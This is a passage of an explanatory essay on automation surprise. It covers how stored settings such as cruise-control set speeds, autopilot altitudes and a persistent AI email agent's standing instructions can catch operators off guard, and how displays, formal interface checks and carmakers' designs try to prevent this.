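# Showing Operators the Stored Settings of Automated Systems, from Cruise Control to Persistent AI Agents

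## Stored settings, forgetting and automation surprise

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen. A driver who reaches 110 km/h and presses a button, for example, stores 110 as the set speed. Tapping the brake pedal switches cruise control off, but the system can keep the set speed, as it does in the 2022 Wagoneer, according to Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems*. If the driver then leaves the motorway, spends half an hour in town traffic, turns on to a country road at 60 km/h and presses "resume", the car accelerates towards 110. This will frighten a driver who has forgotten the set speed, even though every part of the car is working. Kia's *Resuming Cruise Control* warns drivers to check the driving condition before they press the button, because the speed may rise or fall sharply.

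The set speed is one example of a stored setting, a value or instruction that an automated system keeps and will act on later without anyone repeating it. A thermostat stores a temperature, an autopilot stores an altitude, and an online account stores a list of apps that may read the owner's mail. People forget these settings because automation lets them turn their attention to something else. The obvious remedy is a display that shows the operator what the system has stored, but whether it works depends on why the operator is unaware of the setting. Much of the thinking about this comes from the study of aircraft cockpits and, before that, text editors.

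### Modes, mode errors and surprises

A mode is a condition of a machine that determines how it behaves and what the operator's actions do. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player, but the television turns off because the remote is in TV mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes such errors to the combination of a user who loses track of the current configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. A designer can therefore reduce mode errors by making the mode easier to see or by building a machine with fewer modes. Aviation Today reports that some owners of universal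 remotes avoided the modes by throwing the remote away and going back to a separate one for each device, despite the clutter.

Mode confusion is the state of mind behind the error, in which the operator has a wrong belief, or none, about the machine's mode. It can last harmlessly for an hour before a button press or an action by the machine exposes it.

The driver on the country road does not quite fit this description. She may know that the cruise control is on standby and that "resume" will start it, but she does not know the stored speed. A dashboard lamp labeled "cruise" does not show it, and other machines can likewise display their mode correctly without showing their stored settings.

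Either failure can end in an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect, whether or not it is working as designed. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used the term for cases in which the autopilot and related systems surprised air crews by acting or failing to act. In their account, the surprise starts with a gap between what the crew believe the automation is set up to do and what it is actually set up to do. They judged the danger greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Stored settings easily create the first of these conditions, because the automation can act on an instruction that the operator gave long ago.

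"Resumption" has two senses here. Automation resumes when it takes control again using a stored setting, as the car does when the driver presses the button. A person resumes when they return to automation that has been running unattended. Automation can also resume without a command. Volvo Cars' *Managing the speed of the Adaptive cruise control* explains that when a driver overrides the cruise control by pressing the accelerator to exceed the set speed, the system stays engaged and returns the car to the last stored speed once the driver releases the pedal. The driver may have forgotten that the system is on, as a driver on an exit ramp had in a 1997 incident.

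### Machines that change mode on their own

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman classified mode errors as a type of slip, an action that a person performs without intending it. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In a mode error, the person misreads the situation, then forms an intention that would be sensible if the reading were right and carries it out properly. Most of the mode errors in his collection came from computers. Text editors of the period had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, along with the usual means of undoing the damage. Norman also mentioned digital wristwatches and aircraft autopilots, whose displays and buttons change meaning with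 the mode.

Norman puts forgetting in a different category. An intention can fade while the person continues the movements it started, which left one of his informants staring into a refrigerator and wondering why he was there. In another example, a man sets out for the fish shop along his usual route home, misses the turn, and arrives home without any fish. A forgotten intention of this kind lapses unless the person has already entered it into a machine. The car still goes to 110 km/h after the driver has forgotten that setting.

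The older idea of mode error also fitted poorly with machines that carry on by themselves. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that the autonomy of newer systems had produced a new type of mode problem. They had set out the reasoning at length in a report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). The early research, they wrote, dealt with fairly simple devices that only reacted to the user, so losing track of the mode did no harm until the user acted. Early automated systems were similarly forgiving because they had few modes, they could show the current one in a single place, and mistakes took effect soon enough for operators to notice and correct them.

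The Flight Management System of a modern airliner can control the aircraft from takeoff to landing along a route that the pilots program. It changes mode when a pilot commands it, but also when the aircraft reaches an altitude programmed earlier, or when its protective functions intervene to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot's belief about the current mode can therefore become false without the pilot doing anything, and the pilot may fail to intervene because he or she doesn't know what is happening. A wrong setting may also have no visible effect for a long time, which makes it harder to trace. For these reasons Sarter and Woods emphasized mode awareness, the supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do. They borrowed three questions that Earl Wiener, who also studied cockpits, had often heard from pilots (what is it doing,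 why is it doing that, and what will it do next?) and added a fourth about how the aircraft got into that mode.

The crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 shows how an old setting can change what a new command does. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude during the approach when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had entered earlier. The automation had therefore already entered a phase for capturing that earlier altitude, and selecting a lower altitude in this phase activates a mode called OPEN DESCENT. The throttles went to idle, and the automation held the target speed by pitching the aircraft into an excessive rate of descent, regardless of any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not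 know how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, so he would not have expected the mode to change and may not have been watching the indicator that showed it.

### Four ways to lack a setting

In the simplest case, the operator has forgotten a setting they chose. A driver sets cruise control to 110 km/h and half an hour later cannot recall the speed. A display can fix this almost completely, because seeing the number reminds the driver of both the setting and its purpose.

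Other operators never knew the stored setting. When someone borrows a car or takes over the driving at a service station, the previous driver's speed is still in the memory. In its instructions for Distance Pilot DISTRONIC, an adaptive cruise control (one that also slows the car to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead), Mercedes-Benz addresses drivers who do not know the stored speed. A display can show them the value, but it also has to draw their attention to the setting and make clear what it is. A person who does not know that a setting exists has no reason to look for one, and a bare "110" on the dashboard may mean nothing to someone who has not used the system.

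An operator may also clearly remember a setting that someone else has since changed. Sarter and Woods point out that many systems accept input from several people without requiring them all to consent, and that the problem is worst when two experienced operators have developed different habits of use. An accurate display of the current value may still fail, since an operator who feels sure of the setting does not check it. Notifying the operator of the change and who made it is more likely to work. Sarter and Woods suggested something similar, a "history" display that would trace the instructions given to an automated system and the system's behaviour.

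Finally, the operator may know the value but not its effect. Suppose a driver with adaptive cruise control set to 110 has followed a lorry at 80 for twenty minutes. When the lorry turns off, the car surges forward. The driver could have stated the set speed at any point, but had forgotten that the car would accelerate to it as soon as the road was clear. The pilot at Bangalore presumably knew which altitude he had just selected. Repeating the number to either of them would not help. They need to see the consequence, get better training, or have a machine with fewer such consequences.

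Showing the effect of a stored setting is harder than showing its value. Sarter and Woods wanted their history display to include predicted behaviour too, but conceded that it would have to be "intelligent", because what the automation does next depends on future events. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues later reviewed existing displays in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* and found them often simple and sometimes outdated, yet still hard to extend without overloading the user. They considered prediction a promising way to reduce the need for separate mode indicators.

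### How a display replaces memory with perception

*How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, describes a display that does this job well. Hutchins follows the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner through the descent to landing. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings (flaps and slats) to maintain enough lift, and each configuration has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do, the pilots look up the speeds for the current weight on a card. They then slide small markers, called speed bugs, around the rim of the airspeed dial to those speeds, which are 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots in Hutchins's example.

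The bugs let a pilot on the approach check speed by looking at whether the needle is getting close to a marker, instead of recalling each speed, reading the dial and comparing the two figures. Another bug, the orange "salmon bug", marks the speed commanded to the autothrottle or to the flight director (the instrument that guides the pilot's steering), so it displays a stored setting in the strict sense. Its base is about ten knots wide on the relevant part of the scale, so if the needle points at any part of it, the pilot can see without arithmetic that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. The bugs replace recalling with looking, and remembering becomes a property of the whole cockpit, people and instruments together. Hutchins insists that they do not improve the pilot's own memory.

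This case suits displays better than most, for two reasons. The pilots still have to remember what each bug stands for, but they are trained and do this on nearly every flight. Procedure also requires both pilots to check their bugs against the card and each other's dial before landing, and to confirm the check aloud, whereas a driver has no checklist and no second pilot. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* objects that Hutchins's account falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Hutchins himself called his account stylised, and he took the procedures from an airline's operations manual, so it is most safely read as explaining how the bugs work when the crew follow the manual.

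A display can therefore substitute for memory if the operator sees and understands it before taking the action that depends on it.

Operators can miss information even when it is displayed. Woods and Sarter write that crews generally discover their mistaken beliefs when the aircraft does something odd, rather than from the displays. Pilots check the mode indicators when they expect a change instead of watching them constantly, so they can miss changes they don't expect. Because pilots' eyes are often busy, Sarter and Woods raised the possibility of signalling mode changes by sound or touch.

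An operator can also misread a display while looking at it. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, and the mode determines which one the number sets. Although 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees are hard to confuse when spoken, they look almost the same in the window.

To prevent surprise, a display must show the stored setting before the automation acts on it. Norman observed that people can catch a slip only if feedback shows them the gap between what they intended and what they did, but such feedback comes after the act has begun. A crew that notices its mistake only when the aircraft has flown past the point where it should have begun to descend may not have enough room to recover. A driver therefore needs to see the set speed before pressing "resume" or, in an override, before lifting off the accelerator.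 If the set speed lights up only once the car is accelerating, it comes too late to prevent the surprise, though it does explain it.

### Agents that keep their instructions

In 1998 Woods and Sarter quoted a wry definition of an agent as a program whose controls make it so hard to understand that people end up treating it as a "quirky, but powerful, person". The agents discussed here are AI systems that carry out tasks with software on a user's behalf. A persistent agent keeps goals, memory or permissions between sessions and can act while its user is away.

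Suppose a woman begins an evening class in March and tells her email assistant to keep her Thursday evenings free. This is a standing goal, which the agent should keep pursuing until someone changes or withdraws it. She also allows the assistant to send replies in her name. This is a standing permission, which authorises later actions without a new request. The class ends in June. In October her sister invites her to a birthday dinner on a Thursday. The assistant politely declines while she is at work, and she finds out from her sister.

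This surprise is smaller than an email agent deleting its owner's messages, but it has the same parts as the one on the country road. She forgot an instruction that the system had kept, and everything worked as designed. It also involves both senses of resumption, because the agent took up an old goal when a new message arrived, and she came back that evening to a mailbox that had been running without her. A settings page with the line "keep Thursday evenings free" would have reminded her of the instruction if she had opened it, but it would not have made it obvious that the agent would turn down her sister. She would also have had to see it before the reply went out, when she was not looking at the mailbox.

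## A forgotten cruise control on an exit ramp

A stored setting can surprise someone at the controls just as badly as someone who is away, like the woman with the evening class. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident that happened to Asaf Degani on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was slow, at about 40 mph (64 km/h). Bored and tired, he turned on the cruise control and pressed the "set speed" button to hold the car at 40. Several minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control and drove at 60 for some ten miles, or about ten minutes. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and nothing in that type of car indicated that it was.

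The exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill, and ended in a curve into a busy intersection. Degani knew the ramp and planned to lift his foot off the accelerator, let the car glide and take the curve slowly. This worked until the speed dropped just below 40 and the cruise control took over. He was not expecting the jolt and lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty at that late hour.

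The cruise control had worked as designed throughout. Pressing the brake would have disengaged it, so a driver who braked on the way down would have avoided the surprise and never known that it had come close to happening.

### Five levels of control

To explain the incident, Andre and Degani modelled the car and its driver together. Each level in their model pairs a condition of the cruise control with what the driver is doing about the car's speed. This table adds short names for convenience, and its last column gives the transitions Andre and Degani describe.

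| Level | Cruise control | Driver | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Off | Controls the speed | Switching on leads to 2 |
| 2. On | On, with no speed stored | Controls the speed | Pressing "set speed" leads to 5; switching off leads to 1 |
| 3. Stored | On, with a speed stored, but not engaged | Controls the speed | Pressing "resume" leads to 5; switching off leads to 1 |
| 4. Overridden | Engaged, but not controlling the speed | Holds the car above the set speed with the accelerator | **Automatic: when the car slows to the set speed, the level becomes 5**; braking leads to 3; switching off leads to 1 |
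| 5. Active | Engaged and controlling the speed | Idle | Pressing the accelerator leads to 4; braking leads to 3; switching off leads to 1 |

The model uses Statecharts, a diagram language in which one state can sit inside another. "Active" sits inside "engaged", which sits inside "speed set", which sits inside "on". Leaving an outer state means leaving every state inside it. Braking takes the system out of "engaged" but not out of "speed set", so the system keeps the stored speed. Switching the system off takes it out of "on", the outermost state, so in this model the stored speed is lost.

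Only the change from overridden to active happens without the driver doing anything at that moment. Degani did lift his foot, but the cruise control did not become active until the car had slowed from 60 to 40. Until then, the car behaved exactly as it would have without cruise control. The delay makes the surprise worse, because by the time the car surges the driver is busy with something else, in this case a curve. Sarter and Woods worried about the same problem on a larger scale in airliner autopilots that change mode on reaching an altitude programmed earlier.

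### Predicting the next step without remembering

According to Andre and Degani, to anticipate a machine's next step, a person needs a complete and accurate model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger the transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. Their test also requires that the person be able to tell the current state from a display, without remembering earlier events.

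A universal remote control, their simplest example, fails this test because its buttons look the same in every mode and it has no display. The user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

The car fails as well, even when the driver knows exactly how cruise control works. Suppose she has memorized the table above. She is doing 60 with her foot on the accelerator and wants to know what will happen when she lifts it. She can see that the cruise control switch is on. If she has not stored a speed, the car will keep slowing until she intervenes. If she stored 40 and then overrode it, the car will slow to 40 and stay there. The controls look the same in both cases, so she cannot tell which will happen.

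Andre and Degani call this human-machine system non-deterministic. The cruise control itself has exactly one next step in each state, but the driver cannot see which state it is in and so cannot be sure what it will do next.

The test's rule against relying on memory is sensible for stored settings, because a machine may keep a setting far longer than a person remembers it. Degani forgot his after ten minutes of ordinary driving, even though he researched mode errors. The rule would be too strict for devices in general, since it would fail many that cause no trouble, such as a light switch whose lamp is in another room. Even with stored settings, a driver who set a speed twenty seconds ago hardly needs a lamp to remind her. Degani's incident is a single case that he reported himself, so we can't tell from it how common such lapses are. It does show that a driver can know the machine well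 and still have only memory to go on.

### Three displays for the same car

Andre and Degani conclude that an interface must, at a minimum, give clear feedback about the system's mode. They do not compare particular displays, so the comparison below is derived from their model.

Suppose a driver is doing 55 with a foot on the accelerator and the cruise control switched on. The cruise control may have no speed stored. It may have 40 stored but be disengaged, because the driver braked for a slow lorry a few miles back and then sped up again by foot. Or it may have 40 stored and be engaged, because the driver sped up without braking. The driver now takes their foot off the accelerator. The display might show only an "on" light, the stored speed whenever there is one, or both the stored speed and whether the system is engaged.

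| Condition of the cruise control | "On" light | Number alone | Number and engagement | As the car slows to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, no speed stored | Lit | Blank | Blank | It keeps slowing |
| Stored, not engaged | Lit | 40 | 40, not engaged | It keeps slowing |
| Overridden | Lit | 40 | 40, engaged | Cruise control takes over and holds 40 |

The "on" light is useless for this purpose because it looks the same in every row. It gives no information beyond what Degani already had from the switch.

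Showing only the stored speed is an improvement, because it lets the driver distinguish a cruise control with no speed stored from one that the driver has overridden, which was the ambiguity Andre and Degani found in the car. But the display reads 40 both when the system will stay disengaged and when it is about to take over. To tell which, the driver has to remember whether they pressed the brake, perhaps ten miles ago. A driver who has often braked and then seen 40 on the dashboard without the system taking over could easily conclude that the number has no effect until someone presses "resume".

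A display that shows both the set speed and the engagement status passes. If it reads "40, engaged" while the speedometer reads 55, a driver who understands the system can work out that the car will slow to 40 and no further. She needs both parts. With only an "engaged" light, she would know that the cruise control was going to take over, but not at what speed, which matters a good deal on a curved ramp.

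Manufacturers do build such displays. Jaguar shows "CRUISE OVERRIDE" when a driver following another vehicle on adaptive cruise control presses the accelerator. Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* describes a speed icon that is grey when the system is available but not engaged and blue when it is holding a set speed.

The number alone would still be enough for the driver on the country road, who needs to know only the speed. Whether a display shows enough therefore depends on what its user is trying to do.

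### Checking a display against a task

Degani later worked on the general problem with the engineer Michael Heymann. In *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (2000), they and their colleagues asked whether a display gives operators the information about the machine that they need to perform a specified task successfully and unambiguously. Their analysis covers the machine's behaviour, the task, the user's model of the machine, and the interface. They take the machine's behaviour as given and assume it is deterministic, so any ambiguity must come from what the user knows or can see.

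They illustrate the idea with an abstract machine. The user gives a command, and the machine passes through one or more intermediate states to a final state. A condition inside the machine decides which intermediate state comes next. If the task is only to reach the final state, the user need not know about the condition, because every route ends there. If the task is to pass through a particular state on the way, the user has to know whether the condition holds before giving the command, so the interface has to show it. Another condition further along that route affects neither task, so the display can leave it out.

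A user who understands the deciding condition but cannot see it has a correct model and an inadequate interface, and Degani and colleagues point out that this cannot guarantee correct use. The driver who has learned the table by heart is in this situation. The reverse failure occurs when a user does not know that the condition exists. Displaying it would not help, because the user would not connect the reading with anything the machine does. A driver who believes that pressing the accelerator cancels cruise control, as it does in some designs, might look at "40, engaged" and not foresee the surge.

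Their larger example is an airliner's autopilot, whose behaviour they worked out from extensive flight simulations. The pilot dials in a target altitude, and as the aircraft approaches it, the autopilot automatically switches to a "capture" mode that levels the aircraft off. The pilot can still change the target during the capture, but the effect depends on the altitude at which the capture began. In an invented example, an aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet began its capture at 9,400 and is now passing 9,700. If the pilot dials in 9,500, the autopilot still has an altitude to capture, because 9,500 is above the starting point. If the pilot dials in 9,300, the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude limit.

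The instruments show the pilot the altitude setting, the vertical speed setting, the current mode and the current altitude, but not the 9,400 feet at which the capture began. The autopilot stored that figure without any pilot choosing it, and will use it. Even a pilot who knows the rule cannot apply it without knowing that figure. Both new targets are below the aircraft and look equally reasonable from the cockpit.

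Degani and Heymann developed this kind of analysis into a general method in papers published in 2002 and 2007. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) summarise how the checking works in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*. The analyst combines a formal model of the machine with a formal model of the user's understanding of it, then searches the result for states that indicate mode confusion.

A cruise control has few enough states to search by hand. Suppose the driver thinks that pressing the accelerator cancels it, and both models start in the active state at 40. When she presses the accelerator, the machine moves to overridden, while her model moves to stored. When she lifts her foot, the car slows to 40 and the machine returns to active, but her model stays in stored. The search has found a state in which the machine is controlling the speed and the driver believes that she is. An autopilot has far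 too many combinations to search by hand, and several research groups have used software instead.

Degani and Heymann also proposed an algorithm that applies the method in the other direction, starting from the task and generating the interface and the matching information for the user manual. The display should be correct for the task and as small as possible, so the designer has to know which states can safely look alike. Two states can share a reading if the user does not need to tell them apart for the task now, and no later event will lead from them to states the user does need to tell apart.

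Suppose the driver needs to know whether the car will hold the set speed if the pedals are left alone. Overridden and active can share the reading "engaged", because the car will hold the speed in both, and braking or switching off has the same effect on each. Stored and overridden need different readings, because the car will hold the speed in overridden but not in stored. On and stored also need different readings, because the car won't hold the speed in either, but pressing "resume" changes that only in stored. The five levels therefore need four readings, which a display of the number and engagement status provides together with the on/off switch.

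### Whether anyone reads it

The formal check establishes only whether the information is available. A stored speed shown in tiny grey digits behind the rim of the steering wheel would pass as well as one in large, bright digits. Degani and colleagues saw their work as filling a gap, because most research on display design had dealt with how well the format suited human perception and thinking, and much less with how the interface related to the machine behind it. Designers need to consider both.

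It also needs a description of what the user believes. Bredereke and Lankenau note that extracting a mental model from an individual is difficult and expensive, and that the model changes as the person learns and forgets. Analysts can instead use training material to model a generic user who remembers the whole manual. Any confusion they find even in this user may well recur among real users, who concentrate on the knowledge they assume is relevant to their task. At the top of the ramp, Degani was thinking about the slope and the curve, and he had no reason to think about cruise control.

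Bredereke and Lankenau's survey reports a criticism by Hourizi and Johnson that mode error alone does not explain surprises, because people perceive selectively and tend to confirm the mode they already expect. A driver convinced that she is driving manually may see a lit symbol and explain it away. The drivers who most need the display may therefore be the least likely to believe it.

Uncertainty does less harm than false confidence. Bredereke and Lankenau define the absence of surprise as a match between what the machine does and what the user's model allows. If users know they are unsure what to expect, their model allows either outcome. A driver who is unsure whether the cruise control is engaged can press the brake to make sure it is off, but Degani had no doubt and so did not press it.

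He forgot the cruise control at some point during the ten miles, and nothing exposed the mistake until the car slowed to just below 40 mph, so there was plenty of time for a display to remind him. But a light reading "40, engaged" would have looked the same throughout, even when he lifted his foot. To benefit from it, a tired man at the end of a long stretch of highway would have had to glance at a light that had been on for ten minutes and think about what it meant for the ramp.

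## How production cars show, keep or erase the set speed

A carmaker can keep the set speed in view, show it briefly when the driver presses "resume", or have the car erase it. Each approach helps some drivers but not others. Adaptive cruise control adds a difficulty, because the car may return to the set speed without the driver pressing anything.

### A number that arrives with the acceleration

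Land Rover's *Adaptive cruise control* warns drivers to use the resume button only if they know the set speed and intend to return to it. When they press the button, the message centre shows the set speed for four seconds. This message comes too late to help a driver who has forgotten the speed follow the advice, because she has already pressed the button.

The 2019 Ram 1500 pickup also shows the last set speed on the instrument cluster when the driver presses "resume", according to the manual on ManualsLib. Like Kia, Ram warns that the vehicle may accelerate sharply. In Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, the set speed appears on the gauge when the system starts operating.

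The timing matters because a car can gain a lot of speed within seconds of the driver pressing "resume". Suppose a car is doing 30 mph with a stored speed of 70 mph, and it accelerates at a steady 2 m/s², a brisk rate that would take it from rest to 60 mph in a little over 13 seconds. Four seconds after the driver presses "resume", the car has gained 8 m/s, or about 18 mph.

| Time after pressing "resume" | Speed | Extra distance compared with staying at 30 mph |
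|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 32 mph | Under 1 m |
| 1.5 seconds | 37 mph | 2 m |
| 4 seconds | 48 mph | 16 m |
| 8.9 seconds | 70 mph | 80 m |

A four-second message would disappear with the car at 48 mph and still accelerating.

The message is still useful. A driver who looks down at once and brakes after a second and a half has reached only 37 mph. She can also see from the number that the car will keep accelerating to 70 instead of settling at 40, which she couldn't tell from the feel of the acceleration alone.

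Volvo Cars' *Managing speed with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes an indicator for the stored speed, which the driver changes in steps of 5 km/h by pressing a button. If an indicator like this stays lit on standby, it can show the driver what speed "resume" will restore before she presses it, though she has to glance away from the road to read it.

### Making the car forget

The Opel Astra keeps the stored speed when the driver deactivates adaptive cruise control but deletes it when the driver switches off the system or the ignition, according to the manual on ManualsLib. Land Rover's system also clears the stored speed when the ignition goes off, when the system has a fault, or when the car reaches its maximum speed.

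Erasing the set speed when the driver switches off the ignition solves the problem of the borrowed car, because the next driver has no earlier speed to resume. It does not help the driver on the country road, who never switched off the engine.

Some Toyotas may erase the set speed sooner. In *08 Cruise Control hates to Resume*, a thread begun in 2007 on the owners' forum PriusChat, a Prius owner complained that "resume" worked about one time in ten and asked whether to take the car in for service. Other owners replied that Toyota had designed it that way. Two wrote that the car erases the set speed once it slows to more than 25 km/h below it, while another had thought this happened below 40 km/h, whatever the set speed. The owner of a 2010 Prius later reported that his car keeps the speed until he turns off the car or the cruise control. These are drivers' accounts of their own cars, so they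 are weak evidence of what Toyota built.

The rule they describe is still sensible. On the country road, slowing from 110 km/h to town speeds would have erased the set speed, and "resume" would have done nothing. One owner blamed lawyers for the design, but another defended it, arguing that a driver who has had to slow down so much may be in different traffic conditions.

Erasing the set speed can also surprise drivers. The owner who started the thread would accelerate to 40 or 50 mph, operate the resume lever and take their foot off the accelerator, and the car would slow down. The owner suspected a fault, but the cruise control was apparently working as designed. Losing speed unexpectedly is usually less dangerous than gaining it, but may not be when a lorry is close behind. A display that went blank when the set speed was erased would have explained why the car slowed, so showing the settings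 is useful even in a car that erases them.

Neither rule would have helped Degani on his exit ramp, because the cruise control was still engaged and an engaged system has to keep its set speed.

### Speeding up without a button press

The international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2018), defines the set speed as the maximum desired speed while the system is in control. Behind a slower vehicle, the system maintains a time gap instead, and the set speed has no visible effect. According to Ram's manual (ManualsLib copy), this continues until, for example, the vehicle ahead speeds up past the set speed, leaves the lane or leaves the sensor's view.

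The stored speed can be much higher than the car's actual speed. Volvos with an automatic transmission can follow another car down to a standstill, but the lowest speed a driver can store is 30 km/h. A Volvo following traffic at 10 km/h therefore holds a stored speed at least three times as high, and possibly twenty times, which the driver may have chosen an hour earlier on an empty road.

In the Astra manual on ManualsLib, Opel warns that the system can lose the vehicle ahead on curves, even if that vehicle is still there. After a sudden lane change, the system also needs time to detect the next vehicle, and in the meantime it may accelerate instead of braking.

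Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with speed-controlling functions* describes a worse case, in which a driver is following a van at more than about 30 km/h and the van moves aside, leaving a stationary car in the lane ahead. The system ignores the stationary car and accelerates to the stored speed, so the driver must brake. Below that speed, the system brakes for the stationary car. Below 5 km/h, it goes into standby if the vehicle ahead turns away and leaves nothing to follow. Volvo has therefore removed the automatic acceleration at walking pace, when a driver in a car park or a queue would least expect it, but kept it at higher speeds, when drivers presumably want it.

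The earlier arithmetic still applies if the car accelerates because it no longer detects the van. But the driver hasn't pressed a button, so she lacks that cue, and a message triggered by the button would not appear. She needs the set speed to have been on the dashboard all along, and she needs to remember that the car will accelerate toward it when the van moves out of the way.

The 2018 edition of the ISO standard allows two more things that could surprise drivers. It dropped an earlier ban on cars starting automatically after they have stopped in traffic, though Ram still requires the driver to press "resume" or the accelerator after more than two seconds at a standstill, and Honda requires a button or the accelerator when the vehicle ahead moves off. It also lets a device built into the car supply the set speed if the driver opts for this, so the driver may never know what speed was set.

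The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018) reports an experiment on how drivers react when their car keeps losing track of the vehicle ahead. In a simulator, 96 drivers with their cruise control set to 55 mph followed a car going a steady 50 mph on a winding road. Half had ordinary adaptive cruise control, which lost the lead car an average of 47 times in about 20 minutes, mostly on curves. The other half had a hypothetical "cooperative" version, which lost it about as often but accelerated more gently, as if the two cars were in radio contact.

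Drivers with the ordinary system trusted it less and disengaged it by braking 2.0 times on average, compared with 0.68 times for drivers with the gentler one. Within each half, each driver saw one of three displays. The first showed only that the cruise control was on, the second also showed whether it was tracking a vehicle, and the third added a video of the road with a box around the tracked vehicle. The displays made no detectable difference to braking or trust.

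This result favours changing what the car does over telling the driver about it, but only when the surprise is mild. Every driver had been told in the instructions what the set speed was and that the car would accelerate when it lost the vehicle ahead. No one had forgotten this, and the set speed was only 5 mph above the traffic's speed. A driver following a van at 30 mph with a set speed of 70 mph has more to learn from a display.

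### What the standards leave open

ISO's standard covers the basics of the driver interface, including display elements and symbols. SAE International's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Operating Characteristics and User Interface* (J2399, 2021) also sets minimum requirements for how the systems operate and for parts of the interface. It covers when to display the set speed, the time gap and the detection of a vehicle ahead, according to Perrier, Louw and Carsten's *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving* (an HMI is a human-machine interface).

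Perrier and colleagues argue that such documents give designers little help with presenting this information efficiently. Manufacturers display the set speed in different ways. Some mark it with an arrowhead on the speedometer, others add a coloured strip or show only the number, and some use all three. A driver who changes cars may have to relearn where to look.

A draft fourth edition of ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems*, is to replace the 2018 edition. SIS's *Intelligenta transportsystem* (2026), the Swedish standards body's notice of the draft, gives 27 July 2026 as the deadline for comments.

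### The cost of a glance

A display that is always on could distract drivers from the road. The Federal Highway Administration tracked drivers' eyes in its simulator and found that those with the two richer displays looked at them about 2 percent of the time. No glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds, and safety researchers usually worry about glances of two seconds or more. Drivers looked more often when the gap to the car ahead was shrinking or already small, which suggests that they wanted an explanation for what they saw ahead.

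The displays caused little distraction, partly because drivers rarely looked at them. Across all three displays, the eye tracker recorded a median of three glances per driver, typically over nearly eight minutes of steady following. Such infrequent glances also make it less likely that a driver will notice a stored speed on the dashboard before it matters. The experiment also measured glances at tracking messages, since all three displays showed the set speed in the same way. There was only one other vehicle on the road, and the agency recommended tests in more complex surroundings.

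In a study published in 2022, Perrier and colleagues more directly tested how to present the set speed. Each of 23 drivers used three displays in a simulator, and 20 of them provided usable eye-tracking data. The displays were based partly on designs already on the market. The "simple" display wrote the set speed under the cruise control symbol. The "advanced" one also marked it on the speedometer with a blue arrowhead and a blue strip that ran up to 90 mph. The "custom" display had no written number and used a green arrowhead on a blue strip that stopped at the speed limit.

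A recorded voice told the drivers to lower the set speed, raise it to the speed limit, change the distance to the car ahead, or say whether the system had detected a car. When lowering the speed to a particular value, drivers were about 0.27 seconds slower with the custom display than with the advanced one, perhaps because the custom display lacked a number, though the eye tracker was too imprecise to confirm this. When raising the speed to the limit, they were fastest with the custom display, by roughly a quarter of a second. Its strip ends at the limit, so drivers can see at a glance how far they have to go.

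Perrier and colleagues recommend always writing the set speed, and joining any pointer on the speedometer with a coloured strip. Of the 15 drivers they asked, 14 wanted the speed both on the speedometer and next to the symbol. Drivers' preferences did not match their reading speed for the car symbol that shows no vehicle is ahead. Half of those interviewed preferred a hollow symbol to a grey one, but drivers took longer to read the hollow one, with a median of 672 milliseconds against 600.

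These differences are small, and the analysis of speed setting left out trials with errors or with the longest glances. It measures how long a successful reading takes a driver who knows she needs one. A quarter of a second matters when she is changing a setting in traffic, but much less when she has forgotten the setting and has no recorded voice to tell her to look.

In one version of the car, the cruise control could follow another vehicle down to a standstill but could not be set below 20 mph. While the driver was adjusting the set speed, the strip on the custom speedometer turned green and shrank to show only the speeds she could choose. Although the display was accurate, only four of the 12 drivers with this version worked out what the two ranges meant.

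### Pictures, words and missing knowledge

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have found similar limits in displays for Level 2 cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding of driving control*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,080 people with experience of such cars one of 45 dashboard images and asked who was controlling the car. The images combined three pictures of adaptive cruise control, five of lane keeping, and three ways of indicating that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

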